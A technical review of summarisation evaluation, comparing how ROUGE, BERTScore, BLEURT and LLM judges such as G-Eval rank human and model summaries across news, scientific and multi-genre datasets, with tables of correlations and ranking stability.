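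A model trained on BBC introductions learns which facts BBC writers tend to include, as well as the form they use. Goyal and colleagues included QAEval, a metric that depends less on exact wording because it turns the reference into questions and checks whether the candidate summary answers them. On XSum, BRIO still scored 0.224, compared with 0.119 for GPT-3. Part of BRIO's lead therefore probably came from choosing the same facts as the reference, which may not be the facts a reader wants.

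The votes and scores also conflict less directly than the table suggests, because they come from different articles. This matters most for the BBC comparison. BRIO was trained on XSum's articles, which lack their introductory sentence, and it produced very poor summaries for about 30% of the complete BBC articles. The researchers replaced these by hand, either with another of BRIO's candidates or with a new summary that BRIO generated after they deleted the article's first sentence. The new summaries often contained factual errors. BRIO may therefore have written better summaries for the XSum test set than for the articles the readers saw. The CNN comparison does not have this problem, and the researchers noticed no difference in GPT-3's quality between old and new articles.

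### Why reference-free metrics failed too

Goyal and colleagues tested seven metrics that do not use the references and so should not be affected by a mismatch with them. Two measured overall quality and five measured factual accuracy. On the CNN articles, none of the seven ranked the systems as readers did, with GPT-3 first, BRIO second and T0 third. Most of the accuracy metrics gave GPT-3 low scores on these articles, although the researchers rarely found a factual error when they read its summaries.

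The more abstractive systems generally scored lower. This would also help explain why the metrics did better on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles, where six of the seven ranked the systems in the same order as readers did: GPT-3, T0, BRIO. GPT-3 copied less than BRIO from CNN articles but more than BRIO from BBC articles, so a metric that rewards copying would agree with readers on the BBC articles and disagree on the CNN ones. Copying can't be the full explanation, since T0 reworded BBC articles even more than BRIO did and still outscored it on those six metrics. Some of the agreement on XSum may reflect a real difference in quality, because readers who voted BRIO worst often said its summaries contained misleading or incorrect information.

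The researchers traced the failures to how these metrics had been built. Two of the accuracy metrics, FactCC and DAE, were trained on reference summaries as examples of accurate text. They need no reference when they score a summary, but they still give higher scores to text that resembles one. Others, such as QuestEval and QAFactEval, were not trained this way, but their designers had chosen and tested the components on the output of fine-tuned systems, so the errors and wording of those systems influenced the metrics' design.

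### Ratings and scores for the same summaries

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of different articles in a study published in January 2024. They took 100 articles each from the CNN/DailyMail and XSum validation sets, which have references, and collected ratings for summaries of those same articles. Three crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

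The study covered ten language models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua University, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. All ten received five example articles with their reference summaries in the prompt, and the six OpenAI models also wrote summaries from the instruction alone. With BRIO and PEGASUS, this made 18 set-ups for CNN/DailyMail and 17 for XSum. The crowd workers also rated the existing references, without knowing which summaries were references.

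| | CNN/DM faithful | CNN/DM coherence | CNN/DM relevance | XSum faithful | XSum coherence | XSum relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), instruction only | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| BRIO | 0.94 | 3.94 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| Existing references | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |

The references used for scoring received lower relevance ratings than 14 of the 18 set-ups on CNN/DailyMail and 16 of the 17 on XSum. The very low faithfulness figure on XSum is partly due to how the dataset is built. XSum takes a sentence out of the article to use as the reference, so a fact that appeared only in that sentence has no support in the remaining text, even if it is true.

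These ratings also confirm the main finding of 2022 on shared articles. Readers rated GPT-3 above BRIO on five of the six measures, all but coherence on XSum.

Zhang and colleagues then correlated each metric's ranking of the set-ups with the readers' ranking, using Kendall's tau.

| Readers' rating | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM faithful | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| CNN/DM coherence | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
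| CNN/DM relevance | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| XSum faithful | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| XSum coherence | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| XSum relevance | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The three metrics work quite differently but gave almost the same results. Replacing word counts with embeddings or probabilities did not help much here, presumably because all three metrics depended on the same references. On CNN/DailyMail they were a fair guide to relevance. On XSum they were a good guide to coherence but tended to rank less faithful systems higher. BERTScore's tau of −0.23 for faithfulness means that, ties aside, it ranked the more faithful system higher in fewer than four out of ten pairs.

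The researchers point out that the metrics did best on the qualities that the references had. XSum references are coherent but often unsupported by the article, so a system that stays close to them tends to produce summaries that are coherent but unfaithful. Consistent with this explanation, when GPT-3's prompt included five XSum references, its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83, but the share of its summaries that readers judged faithful fell from 0.97 to 0.77.

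Some reference-free metrics did better on faithfulness, since faults in the references could not directly affect their scores. On XSum, QAFactEval and BLANC had correlations of 0.55 and 0.50 with faithfulness, but only 0.16 and 0.10 with coherence.

### A good correlation with a group in the wrong place

Despite the correlation of about 0.7 with relevance on CNN/DailyMail, the fault that Goyal and colleagues had found was still present. When Zhang and colleagues plotted ROUGE-L against readers' relevance ratings, the two fine-tuned models had the highest ROUGE-L scores, above language models that readers considered better. ROUGE-L was useful for comparing the language models with each other. If two of them differed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, readers usually preferred the one with the higher score.

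The misplacement barely lowers tau because it affects few pairs. Eighteen set-ups form 153 pairs, and readers rated five of the language-model set-ups above both BRIO and PEGASUS for relevance. If a metric ranked these two fine-tuned models above all five, it would get only ten pairs wrong as a result. Each wrong pair lowers tau by 2/153, so the total loss would be 0.13. A metric can therefore get every comparison between the fine-tuned models and the best prompted ones wrong and still have a tau above 0.8, so it is useful to check the correlation within each group of systems as well as across the whole pool.

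This result limits the uses of ROUGE-L more than it discredits the metric. A clear difference in ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail could help a developer choose between two prompted models, but the metric would probably have misled a developer deciding whether to replace a fine-tuned summariser with a prompted model.

### New references from freelance writers

To find out how much of the problem came from the references, Zhang and colleagues commissioned better ones. They hired six freelance writers with experience writing blog posts, landing pages or product descriptions, and assigned three of them to summarise each article in a set of 50 from CNN/DailyMail and 50 from XSum. For XSum, the writers saw the complete BBC articles, including the introductory sentence. Each summary was to be about 50 words long, written as if for a newsletter that keeps readers up to date.

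The researchers wanted GPT-3 summaries of the same length for comparison, but GPT-3 consistently exceeded any word limit, so they asked for 25 words and got about 50. Crowd workers judged 93% of a sample of the writers' summaries faithful and gave them 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance. The old references, averaged over both datasets, scored 64%, 3.59 and 3.45. GPT-3's summaries scored close to the writers', at 98%, 4.26 and 4.40.

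The writers' summaries differed greatly in form from GPT-3's. The researchers measured *coverage*, the share of a summary's words that also occur in the article, and *density*, the average length of the passages a summary copies from the article.

| | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 0.81 | 2.07 |
| GPT-3 | 0.92 | 12.1 |

The writers had not been told to rephrase, but they mostly copied a word or two at a time, while GPT-3 copied passages of about a dozen words. In the ten pairs of summaries that the researchers analysed by hand, GPT-3 sometimes copied an entire sentence, and the writers never did.

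In a further test, six annotators compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written which. Overall, they preferred the writers and GPT-3 equally often. They thought the writers' version contained more facts in 51.1% of cases, so the heavier rewording did not fit noticeably more information into the same space. But the annotators hardly agreed about which summary was better. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.07. Each annotator preferred one style fairly consistently. One had also written summaries for the study, in the same abstractive style as the other writers, yet preferred GPT-3's more extractive ones 57% of the time. Two sets of summaries can evidently differ greatly in form even when readers, taken together, like them equally well.

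The researchers then recalculated ROUGE-L for the XSum systems with the writers' summaries as references. The correlation with faithfulness, which had been −0.27 with the old references, became positive. They show this in a plot but give no new coefficient. They made the change only for ROUGE-L and faithfulness on XSum, and they call it an initial study. It doesn't establish that BERTScore or BARTScore would also have improved, or that better references would have ranked the fine-tuned models correctly on CNN/DailyMail.

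### Poor references and references of another form

A reference can be unsuitable for scoring summaries for two reasons. It can be *poor*, meaning that it contains unsupported claims, omits important content or is incoherent. It can also be sound but *differently formed* from a good candidate, for example shorter or more heavily reworded. Better writing fixes the first problem but not the second, because even an excellent 20-word sentence differs in form from a candidate that is a paragraph long. The CNN/DailyMail and XSum references often have both problems, so the two are easy to confuse.

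The freelance experiment is evidence mainly about poor references. When faithful references replaced the unfaithful XSum ones, the metrics' correlation with faithfulness recovered. A closer match in length can't explain the recovery, because the new references, at about 50 words, were much longer than the single-sentence summaries they were used to score. But the new references also differed in form, so BRIO and PEGASUS lost the advantage of having learned to write like the old ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of losing that advantage from the effect of better references.

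*Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) deliberately made references for scientific papers worse by gradually replacing them with three random sentences from the paper, and tracked how well ROUGE-1 agreed with human ratings of relevance. ROUGE-1 was sensitive to the replacement. Random sentences are readable and true to the source, so the references chiefly lost the selection of important content. Their form also changed somewhat, since every altered reference was copied text.

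The best evidence on imitation comes from comparing models against the same references. T0 scored higher than GPT-3 on the other three datasets but not on Newsroom, whose references it had not trained on. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L ranked the language models usefully among themselves but misplaced the fine-tuned models relative to them, using the same references. If those references had simply been too poor to use, the ranking among the language models should have suffered too. An error between the two groups is what one would expect if the fine-tuned models were gaining points for resembling the references.

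Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, again compared three metrics with Zhang and colleagues' human ratings, but used new references. They had two open language models, Qwen1.5-72B and Llama2-70B, write a two-sentence reference for every article. The table shows Kendall's tau between BERTScore and the human ratings. The figures for the original references differ slightly from those of Zhang and colleagues.

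| Ratings | Original references | Qwen1.5 references | Llama2 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum relevance | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| XSum coherence | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| CNN/DM relevance | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SummEval relevance | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The large improvement for relevance on XSum is hard to attribute to a single cause, because the new references probably have better content than the old ones and are also written in the manner of the prompted models that make up most of the pool. The SummEval result is easier to interpret. All of its systems had learned from the original references, so references written by a language model should resemble their output less in form than the originals did. The correlation nearly doubled anyway, which suggests that the original references were a poor guide to relevance even for systems trained to imitate them. The decline for coherence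 on XSum fits the pattern that Zhang and colleagues described, since coherence was the one quality in which the old references were good.

Xu and colleagues also used the new references to score small language models, and the ranking favoured prompted models. PEGASUS averaged 62.1 on BERTScore, on a scale from 0 to 100, while TinyLlama, a general model with 1.1 billion parameters, averaged 67.6. People did not rate these summaries, so TinyLlama may have written better ones. But one would also expect this gap if references in a language model's style favoured other language models, as the original references had favoured fine-tuned systems.

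Good references do not guarantee a useful metric. *References Matter* found low correlations on GUMSum, a collection of texts from 12 genres, even though its references were good. The five human summaries per text follow detailed guidelines, and three trained annotators rated them about as highly as summaries from Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. For relevance, the human summaries averaged 4.22 out of 5, and the four models' summaries averaged between 4.07 and 4.26. Differences in form may have contributed to the low correlations, and so may the nearly equal quality of the four models, which left little difference for a metric to detect.

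### Has anyone repeated the result with newer models?

The faults of the news references are now well known in the field. *SCURank* (2026), a paper on ranking candidate summaries, treats the quality problems in CNN/DailyMail and XSum as established, citing Zhang and colleagues as confirmation. But each later study of newer models repeats only part of the original design, which requires readers' ratings and metric scores for both fine-tuned and prompted systems.

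The most extensive human ratings come from Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They compared human references with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five datasets, covering Chinese novels, science news, news stories with several sources, recorded talks and EU law. This time readers ranked the references above every model, preferring the human summary in 66% to 90% of pairings, depending on the model and dataset. They found the references more informative and more faithful, but GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent.

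Because the models might have seen the references in training, the researchers had crowd workers write 120 new summaries from the same instructions the models received. With these summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* thus contradicts Zhang and colleagues' finding that references were rated low, but it used other kinds of text, and people had written most of its references as summaries. It did not include fine-tuned systems or test ROUGE or BERTScore against the ratings. The human and model summaries still differed in form, with the human ones using a more varied vocabulary, compressing the source more and following its order less closely.

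Human summaries can compare well with models' summaries in medicine too. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), evaluators rated the specialists' summaries above GPT-4o's on correctness, completeness, conciseness and usefulness. The differences between the specialists and Claude Sonnet were not statistically significant. How well a reference compares with a model's summary therefore depends on who wrote the reference and for what purpose, so the low ratings of the CNN/DailyMail and XSum references may not hold elsewhere.

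Scoring methods also conflict when every system is prompted. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) scored five models with ROUGE-L and an LLM judge on two tasks for each of two document collections. The two methods ranked different models first in all four cases. For single government reports and bills, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest ROUGE-L and GPT-4.1-mini had the highest rating from the judge. None of these models had been fine-tuned to match the references' form, so the kind of imitation that helped BRIO can't explain the conflict. Without human ratings, we also can't tell which method's top-ranked model wrote the better summaries.

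## Can human and model summaries be placed on one scale?

Readers can rate a human summary and a model's summary side by side without knowing which is which. Reference-based metrics don't allow such an even comparison, because the human summary is usually the reference, and ROUGE and BERTScore give any summary a perfect score when it is compared with itself. An evaluator therefore needs at least two human summaries of each document to report a human score beside the models' scores.

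### The held-out human score

The usual solution is a *held-out human score*. The evaluator removes one human summary from the reference set, scores it against the others, repeats this for each human summary and averages the results. If a document has three references, the evaluator scores each human summary against the other two, but normally scores a model's summary against all three.

This matters when the metric combines several references by taking the best match, as the multi-reference version of ROUGE does. Suppose three people, A, B and C, and a model summarise the same document, and a metric gives these scores:

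| Summary | Against A | Against B | Against C | Best match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | – | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | – | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The model's summary scores an average of 0.30 against the three people's summaries, the same as theirs score against each other. But its best match is 0.40, while the people's best matches average 0.37. The model's figure is higher only because it is the best of three comparisons, while each person's is the best of two.

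The size of this advantage depends on the number of references. If scores against different references were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best of k scores would be k/(k + 1). A model with k references would then lead a person with k − 1 by

k/(k + 1) − (k − 1)/k = 1/(k(k + 1))

If scores were independent and evenly spread, the lead would be 0.17 with two references, 0.05 with four and less than 0.01 with eleven. Real scores are neither, but an extra reference still helps most when there are few.

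Lin built a correction called *jackknifing* into the original ROUGE software. The program leaves out each reference in turn, takes the model summary's highest score against the remaining references, and averages these scores. In the example, the model gets 0.40 without reference A, 0.40 without B and 0.30 without C, so its average is 0.37, the same as the human figure.

Jackknifing also changes a summary's score when it isn't being compared with a human summary, here from 0.40 to 0.37. The software library described in *SacreROUGE* (Deutsch and Roth, 2020) therefore adds a suffix to the name of every jackknifed metric, to warn users against comparing its scores with those of the ordinary version.

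Averaging over references avoids the problem if the evaluator does it for both human and model summaries. *SummAE* (2019), a study of one-sentence summaries of five-sentence texts, averaged each system's ROUGE over three human summaries. It estimated human performance as both the average and the maximum over all pairs of human summaries. Only the average is comparable with the system scores. In the example above, the maximum would be 0.40, the score of the two people who happened to write the most similar summaries.

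A fair comparison needs the same documents as well as the same number of references. Many datasets have a second human summary for only some documents, and people may agree more closely on those than on the rest. The cleanest comparison uses only documents with several human summaries. For each document, one human summary chosen at random serves as the reference for scoring both another human summary and the model's summary. Repeating the random draw reduces the effect of chance.

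### Agreement between people is not a ceiling

A fair held-out score still measures how closely people agree, and people can write equally good summaries that have little in common. A model can exceed this score without writing better than people do, so the score is not an upper limit for models.

A model that always chose the most typical content and wording could outscore every individual writer on similarity to human summaries. Suppose each summary is a point, and the human summaries are scattered independently around a centre, at an average squared distance of σ² from it. The average squared distance between two human summaries is then 2σ², while a summary at the centre is on average only σ² from each of them. *References Matter* found that summaries by different LLMs vary much less than summaries by different people, especially in syntax and meaning. This makes it plausible that LLM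 summaries lie near the centre, although they could resemble one another without being near the centre of the human ones.

Shared instructions have the opposite effect, because people who follow the same guidelines write in the same form. In *GUMSum*, Liu and Zeldes (2023) asked writers for one sentence of at most 380 characters that could replace reading the text. Writers had to include details such as the people involved, the time and the place, and avoid synonyms for words in the text. For 24 test documents, the researchers compared the systems' scores with the score of a second human summary written to the same guidelines.

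| | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Second human summary | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| BRIO, fine-tuned on GUMSum | 88.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-3 | 88.5 | 42.2 |
| BRIO, trained on XSum only | 87.2 | 36.3 |

BLEURT, a metric based on a BERT model trained to predict human ratings, scores the second human summary almost six points above the best system, while BERTScore separates them by 0.1. Further training on 165 GUMSum documents closed nearly all of BRIO's gap on BERTScore. This training taught BRIO both the guidelines' form and what to include, so the scores alone don't show which narrowed the gap.

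The gap between human and model summaries was much larger in readers' judgments than in BERTScore. Twelve linguistics students preferred the original human summary to the systems' summaries in 83% of cases. The human summary in this comparison was the reference, not the second one in the table, but both writers had the same instructions. GPT-3's summaries were about half as long as the human ones, and the students judged 71% of them only moderately good substitutes for the text.

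### One set of summaries, two opposite rankings

BiomedTLDR, Lyu and Ke's collection of paper abstracts and researchers' notes, shows how much the choice of reference can change the human score. They computed BERTScore twice, once with the notes as references and once with the abstracts.

| Author of the summary | Average words | BERTScore against notes | Rank | BERTScore against abstracts | Rank |
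|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 25 | 0.8824 | 1 | 0.8410 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 0.8817 | 2 | 0.8637 | 4 |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 0.8771 | 3 | 0.8565 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 0.8715 | 4 | 0.8838 | 1 |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 0.8699 | 5 | 0.8694 | 3 |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 0.8592 | 6 | 0.8751 | 2 |

The human notes drop from first place in one ranking to last in the other. The two rankings agree on only 3 of the 15 pairs, so Kendall's tau is (3 − 12)/15, or −0.6. They also disagree about the five models without the human notes, agreeing on 3 of 10 pairs, which gives a tau of −0.4.

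The rankings conflict because they measure closeness to different texts. The models summarized the abstracts, so scoring against the abstracts rewards staying close to the source. About 46% of the distinct words in a human note do not appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models. The abstracts also average 192 words, which favors longer summaries. When the notes are the references, a ranking from shortest to longest matches the BERTScore ranking on 14 of 15 pairs, all except Qwen3 and gpt-oss. When the abstracts are the references, a ranking from longest to shortest matches the BERTScore ranking on 11 pairs.

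The average lengths can mislead because some models occasionally failed to stop. The standard deviation of summary length was about 1,800 words for Qwen3 and 765 for Llama 4. For a paper on immune-system genes in sea urchins, Qwen3 printed a long chain of reasoning about tropical cyclones and power cuts. Llama 4 repeated near-identical sentences about a protein that neither the abstract nor the human note mentions. Qwen3's typical summary is probably much shorter than 153 words, and these failures may partly explain its low score.

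Humans scored only 0.0007 higher than Gemma 3, and the two scores come from different sets of papers, which could easily produce or hide a gap that small. To get a human score, Lyu and Ke took papers with several notes, drew one note at random as the reference, scored the remaining notes against it, and averaged ten rounds. The dataset has 35,626 notes on 29,356 papers, so at most 6,270 papers, or 21%, can have more than one note. The models were also scored against one reference at a time, but they summarised almost the whole collection. Papers that several reviewers chose to annotate may have a more widely agreed main finding, which would raise the human score.

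The length target in the prompt favoured the models, because a model that followed it would match the length of its reference, whereas a researcher writing a note did not know how long another researcher's note would be.

Lyu and Ke point out that the human authors may also have read the whole paper. Their example for a gut bacterium's genome fits this, since the human note gives the number of copies of a particular gene system, which is missing from the abstract. A comparison with the abstract gives no credit for such a fact, however useful it is. Because nobody rated the summaries, neither ranking shows whether researchers or models wrote the better ones.

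Even with the same notes as references, the rank of the human summaries depends on the metric. They came first on ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but second to Gemma 3 on MoverScore, which measures how far the embeddings of one text would have to move to match those of the other. They came fourth on METEOR, which matches words by stem and synonym as well as exact form. METEOR also gives recall much more weight than precision, so extra words lower a summary's score only slightly. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, which both averaged about 60 words, had the two highest METEOR scores.

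### How much depends on who wrote the reference

Lyu and Ke changed the kind of text that summaries were scored against. *References Matter* used human summaries throughout but varied who wrote them, using three collections with several human summaries per document.

| Collection | Documents | References per document | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 | 11 | 43 |
| GUMSum | 48 | 5 | 52 |
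| DUC 2004 | 489 | 4 for most | 12 |

Held-out human summaries scored low on all three datasets. Their ROUGE-L, averaged over references, was 28.5 out of 100 on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum and 24.9 on DUC 2004. If the human summaries are good, as the researchers assume, a good summary can score below 30. These figures are not comparable with the study's LLM scores, which use the best match among all references. The researchers did not jackknife the LLM scores for BERTScore, METEOR and BLEURT either.

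The score of a human summary also depended heavily on its writer. For each SummEval article, the researchers measured the ROUGE-1 gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of 11 human summaries. This gap averaged about 35 points, while the gap between the best and worst of 20 systems averaged less than 20, even though having more summaries normally widens the gap. However, the reference sets differ slightly, and the researchers advise caution in comparing the two figures.

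SummEval also allows human and model summaries to be scored against the same references. It has 11 references per article, the original CNN/DailyMail highlights and ten summaries written by crowd workers. The researchers scored the highlights and every system's output against those ten summaries. On metrics that count shared word sequences, the highlights scored below every system in all but one case. On BERTScore they came close to the LLMs, and on BLEURT they beat all the older systems except one, but none of the LLMs. The researchers attribute the low scores to known faults in the highlights, such as mentions of other articles. Form probably contributed too, since joined-up bullet points written to accompany a story differ from summaries written on request.

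### Does another reference give the same ranking?

Human disagreement about individual documents might average out over a whole dataset. To test this, the study drew one reference at random for each document, ranked the systems, and repeated the process 100 times. It then averaged Kendall's tau over all pairs of these rankings. An average of 1 would mean that the choice of reference never changed the order.

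| Systems ranked | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | METEOR | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, 16 older systems and 4 LLMs | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| SummEval, 4 LLMs only | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| GUMSum, 4 LLMs | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| DUC 2004, 4 LLMs | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

On the full SummEval pool, two ROUGE-1 rankings based on different references agreed on only about three quarters of the pairs, while BERTScore and BLEURT were much more stable. But on GUMSum, BERTScore was the least stable of the five metrics, and its rankings agreed on fewer than 60% of pairs. BERTScore was also the least stable on DUC 2004, where both versions of ROUGE were almost perfectly stable.

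Part of the explanation is that the systems scored closer together on some collections than on others. With all references in use, the four LLMs' BERTScores spanned 0.23 points out of 100 on GUMSum, 0.43 on SummEval and 1.40 on DUC 2004, and BERTScore's stability rises in the same order. When systems are nearly tied, a small change in the references can reorder them, and they may have no real order.

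The number of documents also matters. If the choice of reference shifts each document's score independently, averaging over n documents shrinks the overall shift by a factor of √n. DUC 2004 has about ten times as many documents as GUMSum, so its shift should be roughly a third as large. *References Matter* suggests that DUC's strict length limit also makes its rankings more stable. The three collections differ in documents, length and spread of systems, so we can't isolate the effect of any one of these by comparing their results.

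More references generally made the rankings more stable. On SummEval, ROUGE scored against the best-matching reference needed five to ten references per article to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. Averaging over references worked better than taking the best match, and averaged ROUGE-L was more stable than BERTScore once there were more than three references. Some of this improvement comes from the test's design, because large samples from a fixed set overlap. Any two sets of ten drawn from SummEval's eleven references share at least nine. With entirely new writers each time, ROUGE might need more than five to ten references. Few datasets have even that many, which is one reason some researchers have an LLM produce more.

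### Stable rankings and human ratings

A stable ranking does not depend on a particular writer, but it must also match readers' judgments, because a metric could rank systems by length alone and still be perfectly stable.

On GUMSum, BLEURT's rankings were the most stable, at 0.86, and with all references it ranked GPT-4o first. But the three annotators hired for *References Matter* rated GPT-4o lowest of the four LLMs for coherence and relevance, though highest for factual consistency. The researchers computed no system-level correlation for GUMSum because four systems are too few to judge a metric by.

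Metric scores correlated only weakly with ratings of individual summaries. Adding references raised these correlations on SummEval but had no effect on GUMSum or lowered them slightly. With a single reference, BLEURT was the most stable metric on SummEval but typically agreed with the ratings less well than ROUGE did. It agreed with them better than the word-sequence metrics only when it had several references.

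More references do not always help on news either. SummEval took its ten extra references from *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), which had compared ROUGE with five judges' ratings of each summary. In that study, the correlations weakened as the number of references grew from one to five to ten. Scoring each summary by its best match among the references may be partly responsible, because with enough references even a mediocre summary is likely to resemble one of them. Consistent with this, *References Matter* found that ROUGE's system-level correlations on SummEval did not generally improve with more references when ROUGE used the best match.

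Ratings can put human and model summaries on one scale without a reference, but the result still depends on which summaries are compared and what the raters are asked. The GUMSum annotators read nine anonymous summaries of each document, five by people and four by LLMs, and picked the best and the worst. If they had picked at random, each summary would have received about 11% of the votes for best and 11% of the votes for worst. An average human summary received 9% of the votes for best and 10% for worst, while Claude 3.5 received 17% and 3%. Liu and Zeldes had found a very different result on texts from the same collection, an 83% preference for human summaries over those from GPT-3 and older systems.

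A single overall rating can also hide that one summary is better in some respects and worse in others. Liu and colleagues collected separate ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 for *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence. An evaluator who combined these ratings into one number would have to decide how much weight to give coherence relative to informativeness and faithfulness.

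### Should evaluators prefer model-based metrics?

*References Matter* recommends model-based metrics when only one reference per document is available, as in most summarisation datasets, and suggests METEOR where cost matters. Its survey of metric use found that evaluators who used LLM judges gave them no reference in 66% of cases.

A newer survey, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers using LLM judges rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Judges have mostly supplemented the older metrics rather than replaced them. About 95% of the papers still used automatic metrics, and ROUGE and BERTScore remained dominant in summarisation. Yang and colleagues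 likewise recommend metrics such as BERTScore or BLEURT where a reference exists.

The advice is sound for a pool like SummEval's, which has many systems of varied quality. There, BERTScore is more stable than ROUGE and, on most criteria, closer to human ratings. The advice is much weaker for comparing a few good LLMs. On GUMSum, BERTScore's ranking was close to arbitrary, and BLEURT's was stable, but there was no evidence that it was accurate. "Model-based" is also too broad a category to guide the choice of metric, because BERTScore and BLEURT behaved so differently on the same summaries.

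For references that differ in form from the candidates, the stability tests offer little reassurance. They replaced one reference with another from the same collection, and the GUMSum and DUC writers had also worked to shared instructions. BiomedTLDR is closer to the case in question, because changing the yardstick from notes to abstracts changed its length, wording and purpose. Kendall's tau between the two resulting rankings can be calculated for each metric from Lyu and Ke's scores:

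| Metric | Tau between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | −0.73 |
| BERTScore | −0.60 |
| MoverScore | −0.60 |
| METEOR | 0.60 |

The embedding-based metrics reversed most of the order, much as ROUGE-L did. METEOR kept most of it, but probably because it emphasises recall, which gave the same longer summaries higher scores against both references. It ranked DeepSeek-R1 first and gpt-oss second both times, while the human summaries came fourth against the notes and last against the abstracts.

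## Do LLM judges treat human and model summaries alike when they see no reference?

An LLM judge can rate a summary against the source document alone. The form of a reference then can't distort the score, and human and model summaries can be scored the same way. But the judge still applies some standard of what is coherent, concise or well written. If it rates phrasing typical of language models more highly than readers do, a human summary will still lose points for its form.

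### How G-Eval rates a summary

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of judgment into a fixed procedure. The evaluator writes a prompt that describes the task and defines one criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The language model writes its own evaluation steps. For coherence, the steps were to find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. The evaluator adds these steps, the article and the summary to the prompt, and the model fills in a form with a single number.

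A model asked for a number tends to give the same whole number again and again, often 3, so many summaries tie. G-Eval therefore weights each possible score sᵢ by the probability p(sᵢ) that the model assigns to it:

score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers estimated them by asking it for each rating 20 times. If the answers were twelve 4s, six 3s and two 5s, the score would be 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 5, or 3.8.

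On SummEval, the average correlation with human ratings across four criteria was 0.51 for G-Eval with GPT-4, 0.39 for BARTScore and 0.23 for BERTScore. Most of G-Eval's correlation came from GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 reached 0.48 when simply asked for a score from 1 to 5, and 0.50 when given the full prompt without the evaluation steps.

The judge also handled rewording better. On the abstractive XSum summaries where BARTScore and BERTScore had done poorly, G-Eval's scores correlated with human ratings of factual accuracy at 0.56 using GPT-4, but at only 0.21 using the weaker GPT-3.5. But the summaries in both tests came from automatic systems, so a judge could do well on them and still be unfair to human writers.

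Even the definition of a criterion can favour one form. G-Eval's definition of coherence requires a summary to build "from sentence to sentence" and not be a heap of related information. Three separate bullet points, like those in the library example, can hardly meet it, however accurate they are. The evaluation steps for coherence also include checking whether the summary covers the key points, so the coherence score partly measures content.

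### GPT-4's ratings of the freelance writers

Liu, Iter and colleagues tested GPT-4 for bias using the freelance writers' news summaries, which annotators had liked as much as a GPT model's. They sorted the pairs of human and model summaries into three groups, depending on whether people had preferred the human summary, preferred the model's or found them equally good. GPT-4 then rated both summaries in each pair. On average, it scored the model's summaries higher in all three groups, including the one where people had preferred the human summaries.

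The researchers offer two explanations. GPT-4 may judge summaries by the same standards that a related model uses to write them. Or the summaries may be hard to rank, since the annotators hardly agreed on which were better. With so little agreement, the division into groups is close to random, so any overall lead for the model's summaries would appear in each group. The division still carries some information, because GPT-4 scored the human summaries higher in the group where people had preferred them than elsewhere.

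The lead was also small, with all the averages between 3.75 and 4 on the five-point scale. Crowd workers who had rated the two sets separately also put the model slightly ahead on faithfulness and relevance, and the writers ahead on coherence. A gap of less than a quarter of a point could therefore come from the criteria as well as from bias. The researchers call their test preliminary and warn that the danger would grow if developers trained models on such scores, because a model could then learn the judge's preferences instead of what readers want.

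### Do judges favour summaries they recognise as their own?

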